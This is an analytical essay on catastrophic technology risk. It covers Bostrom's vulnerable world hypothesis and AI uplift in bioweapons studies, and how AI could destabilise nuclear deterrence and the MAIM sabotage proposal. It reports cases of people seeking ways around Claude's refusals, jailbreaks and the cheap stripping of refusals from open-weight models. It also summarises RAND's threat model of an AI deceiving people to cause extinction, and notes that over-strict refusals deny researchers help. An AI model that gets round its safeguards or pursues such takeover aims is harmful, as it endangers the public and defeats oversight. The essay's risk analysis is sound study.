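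Some surveillance designs would carry less risk. Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies should have to give permission before the system operates, and that officials should see only the information they need. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and preserve present freedoms. He is encouraged that most existing systems have little outside oversight, since this leaves room for obvious improvements. But nobody has shown that such guarantees would hold if a government were determined to remove them.

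Bostrom claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not say that governments should build the Panopticon. He claims that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, so the case for accepting the drawbacks of these measures depends on how likely a black ball is.

### Critics of the hypothesis

Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking, although many people in the technology industry say they can. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone today can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who found no strong trend in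 the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg found that weapons became more lethal extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

The lack of a trend is evidence against the view that the world is becoming steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose hypothesis requires only one exceptional invention. In his imaginary history, a graph of the damage individuals could do would have looked just as flat in 1932. As one of Hanson's readers pointed out, cost per death is also a poor guide when someone can steal a weapon.

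Hanson also objects that "bad cases make bad law". People who plan around extreme and unlikely disasters may design bad institutions, and too much government can also cause extreme disasters. He complains that Bostrom hardly discusses the disadvantages of stronger government and treats them as already well known. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to build the Panopticon, because the probabilities of a permanent tyranny and a black ball are both hard to estimate.

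The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Global Policy*, the journal that published Bostrom's paper. His reply, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, makes two proposals, which he describes as additions to Bostrom's framework rather than criticisms of it. The first is to map how technologies depend on one another, so that researchers can identify black balls and avoid developing them. But the map would also show a member of the apocalyptic residual where to look. Bostrom observes that risk assessment can itself create hazards of this kind.

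Ćirković's second proposal is to reduce the number of people who want destruction. He suggests that totalitarianism produces many of them, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, surveillance intended to stop the apocalyptic residual could make it larger, and governments might respond with still more surveillance.

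A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and the effect would have to be very large to cancel out the benefit of policing. If surveillance stopped 99% of plotters but made ten times as many people want to destroy the world, there would be 800 successful attackers instead of 8,000. That would still be a large improvement if each attacker could destroy one city, but it would make no difference if a single success killed everyone.

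Deradicalisation has the same limit. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving it helps only if it brings the number of attackers below the number the weapon requires, which could be anything from one to many thousands.

### What could count as evidence

Nobody can test the hypothesis directly without risking the disaster it describes. Nielsen rejects the argument that any easy way to destroy the world would already have occurred by accident, because natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and produced them at random. No natural process on Earth was ever likely to assemble an atomic bomb, for example, but somebody who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous arrangements.

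Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, so its inhabitants would have no reason to fear it. But once they learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example still illustrates his point that a world can be vulnerable despite a long and safe history.

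The series Hanson asked for would help show how likely the hypothesis is, especially if it recorded how much money and how many skilled people it takes to kill a given number of people. For nuclear weapons, the important cost to track is that of fissile material rather than energy, since Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. A cheap way to enrich uranium in a small building would bring the world closer to easy nukes, which is why Bostrom advises against research on laser enrichment.

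The cost of defence also matters. Nielsen calls fire a prototype of a recipe for ruin, because one person can start a deadly fire at no cost. Society can live with fire, but only by spending heavily on defence. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection, five times the $55 billion it still lost to fire. A similar estimate for each new technology would show whether defenders could afford to keep up.

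Evidence that a weapon could cause extinction has to cover how far its damage spreads as well as how much it costs to make. A nuclear bomb destroys one place, so destroying each further city takes another bomb and another person willing to use it. If a weapon can copy itself, one weapon and one person might be enough. One of Nielsen's readers thinks that biotechnology and nanotechnology are the only plausible sources of a recipe for ruin, unless physicists are deeply wrong about the laws of nature. Nanotechnology of that kind does not exist, so engineered pathogens are the nearest real candidate.

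## Engineered pathogens

Pathogens copy themselves in the people they infect. Barten and Martin rated biology the most offence-dominant of their six domains. Dario Amodei, a former biologist, considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they could be so destructive and are hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

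### Why attack looks easier

An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders may have to protect billions of people. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

But defenders can stop an epidemic without protecting everybody. If each infected person infects R others at first, and three independent measures cut transmission by the fractions a, b and c, each person then infects

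R × (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

others. The epidemic shrinks once this number falls below 1. If R is 3, two measures that each cut transmission by 40% and a third that cuts it by 20% bring it down to about 0.86. None of the three would be enough alone.

Vaccines and drugs take months to arrive, which is a serious weakness if a disease spreads fast. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and the number of infections doubles every four days. After 96 days the total would in theory exceed 16 billion, so everyone who could catch the disease would already have had it. If people lengthened the doubling time to 12 days, there would be 256,000 cases by then, and a vaccine could still save nearly everyone. The delay therefore matters less if cheaper measures can slow the spread.

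The attacker also chooses the pathogen, and defenders can't stockpile a vaccine for every possibility. But respirators and clean air protect against almost any airborne pathogen. The attacker can't test the weapon on a whole population in advance, and may catch the disease.

Successful attacks have been extremely rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim explains that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with its trained scientists, fell far short of its aims. This record is reassuring about attackers without capable AI, but it is a weaker guide to the future if AI can supply the missing expertise.

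### How much AI helps beginners

The largest public laboratory trial found that access to AI models had little effect on novices' performance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

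Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The success rate with AI could have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

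Bad advice explains part of this result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice at one planning step, but the new study found that only 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

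Researchers disagree about how much protection a lack of practical skill provides. *Tacit Knowledge* (Olvera) argues that written instructions have been available for decades, but that people learn laboratory work through years of failure under a mentor. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) answers that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. Chemistry is an imperfect guide to biology, but the case shows that a determined person can acquire some difficult skills.

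AI helps much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no difference in one long virology exercise. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that beginners with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

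Beginners don't make full use of what an AI model can do. On a test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Part of the gap between the beginners and the models alone may reflect the beginners' use of older models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 assumes, as a precaution, that Mythos 5.1 can give someone with a basic technical education significant help with a known weapon. It concludes that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. The model was often too optimistic, and users who knew enough to challenge it were more likely to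 catch its errors.

Trained people, whom Hong and colleagues' trial did not test, may therefore gain more than beginners. The security researcher Filippa Lentzos similarly says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI amplifies existing expertise in organisations that already have laboratories. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still considers the overall effect of today's chatbots relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*. He expects more change from models built specifically for biological research.

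The evidence supports a modest present risk from beginners and a larger one from people with some training. It doesn't support the claim that anyone with a chatbot can now start a pandemic. But the most reassuring trial used models from 2025, and its participants were held back by planning errors of a kind that better models remove.

### What control of AI changes

An AI that refuses to help with a biological weapon does so because its developer wants it to refuse. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, and Anthropic relaxes some biological safeguards for vetted researchers who use Mythos. This is a sensible way to support medicine, but it shows that the restrictions depend on the operator. A government that owned an obedient model could order it to help with a weapon.

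In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24. Some had looked for ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. The requests appear to have come from state laboratories, which might in future be able to use their own models, according to enikos.gr. The requests do not prove that anyone was making a weapon, because similar research can help prepare for pandemics.

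Better control would help prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its developer's restrictions. UK AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. If control were perfect, outsiders could not override the developer.

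With open-weight models, anyone who downloads a copy becomes its operator. Esvelt's team showed that retraining a copy to stop refusing harmful requests is cheap. The operator can also switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't repair the copy afterwards. Better control would only make the altered copy more obedient to its operator. Refusals by the leading proprietary models therefore protect against misuse only for the few months until open models catch up.

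Refusals also hinder honest researchers. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biologist asked several models about a technique used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer, but all the open-weight models answered, and an expert graded two of their answers above the one from the older Claude Opus 5. One harmless question isn't enough to compare the models' safety, but it shows that a strict filter can deny defenders help even when a determined attacker could get it from another model.

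Some developers withhold specialised biology tools instead of relying on refusals. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), UK AISI has begun to measure whether AI agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information. Withholding the tools will give less protection as agents get better at rebuilding them.

### Defences that could change the balance

If nobody can keep dangerous knowledge secret for ever, the outcome depends on how well people can prevent or contain an outbreak. Five defences need very different things:

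| Defence | What it could achieve | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Makes it harder for unskilled attackers to get materials | Laws that bind every supplier, and AI to recognise unfamiliar sequences |
| Early detection by sequencing | Gives several weeks' more warning | Money and regular sampling; AI helps with the analysis |
| Protective equipment | Keeps essential workers safe from most airborne diseases | Money and stockpiles |
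| Air cleaning and germicidal light | Slows airborne spread indoors, even before anyone notices an outbreak | Money, installation and more research on the light's safety |
| Faster vaccines | Protects people for long periods | AI for design, and money for trials and factories |

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening costs little compared with a pandemic, but a buyer could still get a dangerous sequence from a supplier that doesn't screen. In an open letter in June 2026, scientists and AI executives called for stricter checks. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew qualified praise from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Screening would be most effective against people with little skill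 or equipment and least effective against a state with its own laboratories.

Sequencing can detect a disease that doctors aren't looking for. A laboratory reads the genetic material in waste water or in samples from travellers and searches for anything that is becoming more common. Suppose this detects an outbreak when one person in 100,000 is infected instead of one in 1,000. The outbreak is then 100 times smaller, so the warning comes between six and seven doublings earlier. If infections double every four days, defenders gain about 27 days, which helps only if officials act on the warning.

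Protective equipment needs no new science. A reusable respirator that fits well cuts the amount of airborne pathogen the wearer inhales to about a tenth. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. They would also help keep the workers who supply food, water and electricity on the job. If those workers stayed at home, a disease could kill many more people.

Filters and ventilation reduce airborne disease without requiring people to change their behaviour. Far-UVC, a newer option, is a germicidal light that seems to be much safer for skin and eyes than older types. Eadie and colleagues tested it in a room-sized chamber in 2022 and found that it cut the amount of live airborne bacteria by about 98%. Researchers still have to study its long-term safety and the ozone its lamps produce. In buildings where people spend most of their time together, such measures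 could shift the balance a great deal towards defence, though they do nothing against diseases that spread in other ways.

AI can speed up vaccine design, but most of the delay in 2020 came after design. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the genome, and testing, production and approval took nearly all the remaining time. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024 that meeting this target would have saved about 8.3 million lives in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination. Meeting the target requires factories and trial networks to be ready before an outbreak begins.

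Capable AI can give defenders expertise as well. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, five biologists each worked with AI specialists for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Turning such a plan into a resistant crop in farmers' fields would still take much more work.

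Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy over $12 trillion. Biology is rated strongly offence-dominant partly because governments have spent so little on defences that already work. Widespread clean air and good respirators could make it much harder to start a pandemic, even for an attacker with excellent AI.

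### Mirror bacteria

Scientists decided that it would be better not to create mirror bacteria than to rely on defences against them. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them.

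Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells but changed their minds after studying the danger. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make them without strong new evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support such work. They considered vaccines and drugs, but doubted that people could protect whole ecosystems.

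In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists also met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. They found it easier to agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria than to decide which earlier steps were too dangerous. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can produce these molecules without living mirror cells. The biochemist Andrew Ellington thought the alarm was premature and compared a ban to forbidding the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

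The warning came at a good time, because little money was at stake and only a few laboratories had the relevant skills. But the UNESCO recommendation and the scientists' promises are not binding law. They also depend on the work remaining difficult, and an obedient AI that could replace the experts would make it much harder to stop people from doing it. Scientists have at least shown that people can recognise a technology that might be what Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis calls a "black ball", and decide not to develop it.

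### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

In the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to cause human extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that they counted only the death of every human as extinction, and considered whether an AI could cause it but not whether one would try. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI but could not be ruled out. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, pathogens worried them more than nuclear war or climate change.

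Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. Many communities would also cut themselves off once they understood the danger. The RAND researchers thought an AI's pathogens might kill nearly everyone they reached. The AI's greatest difficulty would be reaching people who had isolated themselves.

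Others consider extinction more likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century at 1 in 30, though this includes outcomes other than extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biosecurity expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.01%. Informed people disagree so much that no single figure warrants much confidence.

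One argument for the higher estimates is that survivors might be too scattered to help one another. If 99.99% of people died at random, a region of ten million would have only 1,000 survivors, who would have to find each other and grow food. Communities might also notice an outbreak too late to isolate themselves. Isolation might not be enough against mirror bacteria, which could be worse than an ordinary pandemic because they might persist in soil and water and destroy crops.

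These arguments make extinction conceivable, but they don't remove the difficulty RAND identified. Besides random individuals, the survivors would include whole communities on islands or in remote areas, with their tools and food supplies intact.

A lone attacker cannot ensure that a pathogen reaches everyone. After its release, the result depends on how it spreads and how people respond, and the attacker may be among the first to die. An attacker able to keep acting after the release could watch for survivors, release more pathogens and sabotage the defences. The RAND researchers thought that, to cause human extinction, an AI would need to aim to kill everyone, control important physical systems, be able to deceive people or persuade them to help, and be able to keep operating without human maintenance.

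A rogue AI is the most natural candidate for causing extinction with a pathogen, because no disease can harm it. Universal and lasting control of AI would remove that threat. A human group with obedient AI would face a further obstacle, because if its members protected themselves from their own weapon, some humans would survive. To cause extinction, they would have to accept their own deaths and leave orders for machines to kill any remaining survivors. A perfectly obedient AI might carry out those orders, but it would need robots that could find the last survivors and maintain themselves without human help.

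## Nuclear-armed states that each control their AI

States have far more money and skill than any cult, and nine of them already have nuclear weapons. If every state uses a control method that keeps working, each government's AI will do what that government intends. No AI will then start a war against its government's wishes, but governments can still choose to fight, as they did before AI existed.

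Nuclear-armed states that each control their AI may fight even if none of them wants conquest. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure that it won't use the new forces against them, so they arm too and everybody ends up less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is worse when attack is easy, because a state that only wants to keep what it has may attack out of fear. Solving the control problem lets a government trust its own AI, but its neighbours still can't be sure how the government will use it.

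Nuclear weapons give states another reason to act quickly. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) defines strategic stability, in its narrow sense, as neither side having an incentive to launch a disarming first strike, which would destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it could use them. If such a strike could work, the side able to launch it would have a reason to fire first in order to win, and the other side would have a reason to fire before it lost its weapons.

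A rival's lead in AI can also make a government think war now would go better than war later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an early lead could speed up further AI research and military technology until other countries could not catch up. Suppose a government thinks it has an even chance of holding off its rival today, but only a 1 in 10 chance in three years. It might attack now even if it would prefer lasting peace, because the rival can't prove that it won't use its future strength.

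Computers that work as intended can increase such fears. The Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. It expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. According to a declassified American review, the figure had fallen to about 45 by 1984, well below the 60 that Soviet officials considered safe. The program's results made them more afraid of an attack that the United States was not planning.

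### Missiles, interceptors and drones

The obvious protection against a missile is to shoot it down. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles, and adapt a formula from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress:

E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles, and D is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides evenly among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. E[S] is the expected number of hits.

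Let A be 100, D 200, P 0.8 and Q 0.9. Each missile faces two interceptors and gets past both with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. On average, four missiles get through and 3.6 hit. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 4% of the missiles still get through, but that is now 40, of which 36 hit.

| Attacking missiles | Interceptors | Interceptors per missile | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
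| 100 | 200 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 1.4 |

Increasing both attacking missiles and interceptors favours the attacker because the ship can survive no more hits than before. To offset a tenfold increase in missiles, the defender needs 15 to 20 times as many interceptors.

With software flaws, by contrast, growing investment first helps attackers and later helps defenders, who can eventually find nearly every flaw. The equivalent for a ship would be a wall of interceptors that blocked every path to it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because so many interceptors would obstruct and destroy one another, and a ship can carry only a limited number.

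Better interceptors would help more than extra ones. If AI raised P from 0.8 to 0.95, two interceptors per missile would let only two or three of the 1,000 missiles through. The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently, however. If a decoy that fools the first interceptor always fools the second, 20% of missiles get through at P = 0.8, instead of 4%.

Drone swarms may be different. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan imagined an attacker sending millions of cheap explosive drones against an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The defenders could launch their own swarm, and unlike interceptors, these drones could hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn. Suppose 100 drones attack and 200 defend, and each defending drone survives long enough to make three attempts, again with an 80% chance of success. Each attacker then faces six attempts, and the expected number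 of hits falls from 3.6 to about 0.006.

That number would still grow tenfold if both swarms did. Further growth would favour the defender only if its drones filled the airspace so completely that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and guns or other weapons may matter more than defending swarms.

### Why peace has rested on retaliation

A ship may survive a few hits, but losing a few cities to nuclear weapons is a catastrophe for a country. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and a defence that stopped 96% of them, as in the example, would still let eight through. Defence has also been expensive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an illustration in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles.

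The nuclear powers have therefore relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. A state has a "second-strike capability" if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to inflict unbearable damage in return. When both sides have one, a first strike is suicidal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

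Peace between nuclear-armed states has depended on two offence–defence balances. Attacks on cities strongly favour offence, but attacks on nuclear forces have favoured defence, because the weapons are easy to hide or protect. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and underground silos. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move around and hide under bridges, in tunnels or under netting.

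This limits what even a much stronger state can do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russia would risk nuclear war over. If retaliation remains credible, a state with a lead in AI should face the same limit.

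### Could AI undermine retaliation?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the communications that carry the order to fire, or build defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar and background noise masks their faint sounds. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided without detecting each other. AI could combine weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes, while underwater drones kept searching. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a reliable system of this kind could erode confidence in a state's ability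 to retaliate.

Winter-Levy doubts that the search for submarines would be reliable enough. It would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't stay at sea for long. The other side could jam or sabotage sensors, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least another 20 years. But the advantage has shifted between submarines and those hunting them before. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean.

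Pimpale is more worried because he thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing most of the engineering and office work. A country with a large lead could then afford satellites to watch all the oceans and find missile trucks, underwater drones to follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States already plans to launch the first of a group of radar satellites in 2028, and its Golden Dome programme is pursuing interceptors in space.

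Pimpale's own figures make missile defence look harder than he suggests. If AI made interceptors ten times cheaper, the one in his example would fall from $10 million to $1 million, the same price as the missile. To give defence the tenfold advantage he imagines, it would have to fall to $100,000, a hundredth of its original price. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI made that work free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale can reply that production also includes a lot of desk work, and that some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Even so, a tenfold saving would require AI to cut most of the cost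 of production as well.

An attacker also needs to find all of a rival's weapons at once. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%, which leaves a 1 in 10 chance that at least one submarine survives, carrying up to 200 warheads. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was.

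A 40% chance of retaliation should deter almost any attacker, but it leaves the defender with a 60% chance of losing every submarine, which would alarm any government. The defender might respond before its rival had a usable first strike. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind could push a state to adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that states on high alert would have to take increasingly ambiguous signals seriously.

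Launch on warning makes technical errors far more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 experts, held just after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. One expert argued that slow decisions can calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy. AI that speeds up decisions could remove that time even if it obeys perfectly. The experts did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous, since it could also improve monitoring and help to verify agreements.

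Better AI probably won't give any state a reliable disarming strike within the next few years. The more immediate danger is that governments will act out of fear that a rival will gain one, and each has to plan for its rivals' secret progress as well as the progress it can see.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to an AI project has a strong reason to stop that project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this incentive to create stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to achieving it.

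The sabotage could escalate from spying on a project to secretly damaging its training runs, then to open cyberattacks on its computers or power supply, and finally to bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a nuclear war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

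A rival's superintelligence could threaten a state whether or not the rival could control it. An uncontrolled AI might harm everyone, while a controlled one could give its owner power over all other states. Solving the control problem would remove the fear of an uncontrolled AI but could increase the fear of domination, because a government that trusts its AI can use it more boldly.

MAIM depends on states being able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot detect a better training method. A state may miss the warning signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

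*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* makes the more basic objection that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Instead, the uncertainty encourages miscalculation and conflict. This is partly because a state retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack that everyone can recognise, but has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, based on a guess. If it waits for certainty, the rival may already have an AI that can defend itself.

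Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. In their view, states will threaten sabotage anyway, so they may as well agree on ways to make it less dangerous. History partly supports them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet cyberattack damaged Iran's enrichment plant. But none of those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Sabotaging an American or Chinese project would be much riskier, and the precedents offer little evidence about whether it would stay limited.

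A state could instead try to reassure its rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes AI chips with built-in limits that outsiders could verify, so a government could show that its AI work did not threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents. Control in the usual sense would not be enough for this, because rivals also need evidence of what the AI's owner has ordered it to do. Pimpale doubts that a country with a clear lead would accept limits that mainly helped everyone else. The best time for an agreement may therefore be before anyone knows who will win.

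### When easier attack leaves states better off

All this suggests that people are safer when attacking is harder. The relationship is more complicated in Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, where two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. As attacking becomes easier, the states' welfare first falls and then rises.

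States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army can then deter an attack. As the advantage shrinks, they must spend more on arms to keep the peace, and eventually war breaks out. Outcomes are worst when the advantage is at an intermediate level, where extra arms make the most difference to who wins, so states spend heavily and fight long wars. If attack becomes easier still, striking first matters more than having a larger army. States then spend less, the war ends quickly, and the winner no longer needs to arm against its rival.

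In the model, a war is a series of operations, each ending in victory or stalemate. Let m measure the attacker's advantage, with m = 1 meaning that neither side has one. The chance of a stalemate is 1/(m + 1), so the expected number of operations is (m + 1)/m. A war lasts 11 operations on average if defence has a 10:1 advantage, two if neither side does, and 1.1 if attack has a 10:1 advantage.

Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Japan, where hundreds of small states fought for more than a century because nobody could conquer and hold much territory. In the late sixteenth century, larger permanent armies and siege cannon made conquest easier. Three successive warlords then unified the country, and over 250 years of peace followed.

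A nuclear version of the dangerous middle would be a first strike that destroyed most but not all of a rival's weapons. A desperate government might still attack, and the retaliation could kill tens of millions of people. A perfect first strike might kill far fewer. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield weapons could keep the toll to tens of thousands, though he also expects this to weaken the taboo against using them. Improvements in attack could therefore make the world more dangerous for years before they made wars short, and nobody could be sure that a first strike would be perfect until they had tried it.

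Bressler and colleagues also limit their result to wars that are worth winning. If the winner loses more than it gains, attacking is never worthwhile, however easy it is. They suggest that nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position, which would offer protection if AI gave attackers an advantage in other kinds of fighting. Effective missile defence would undo this protection, so a shield that seems purely defensive could make it possible to gain from a nuclear war.

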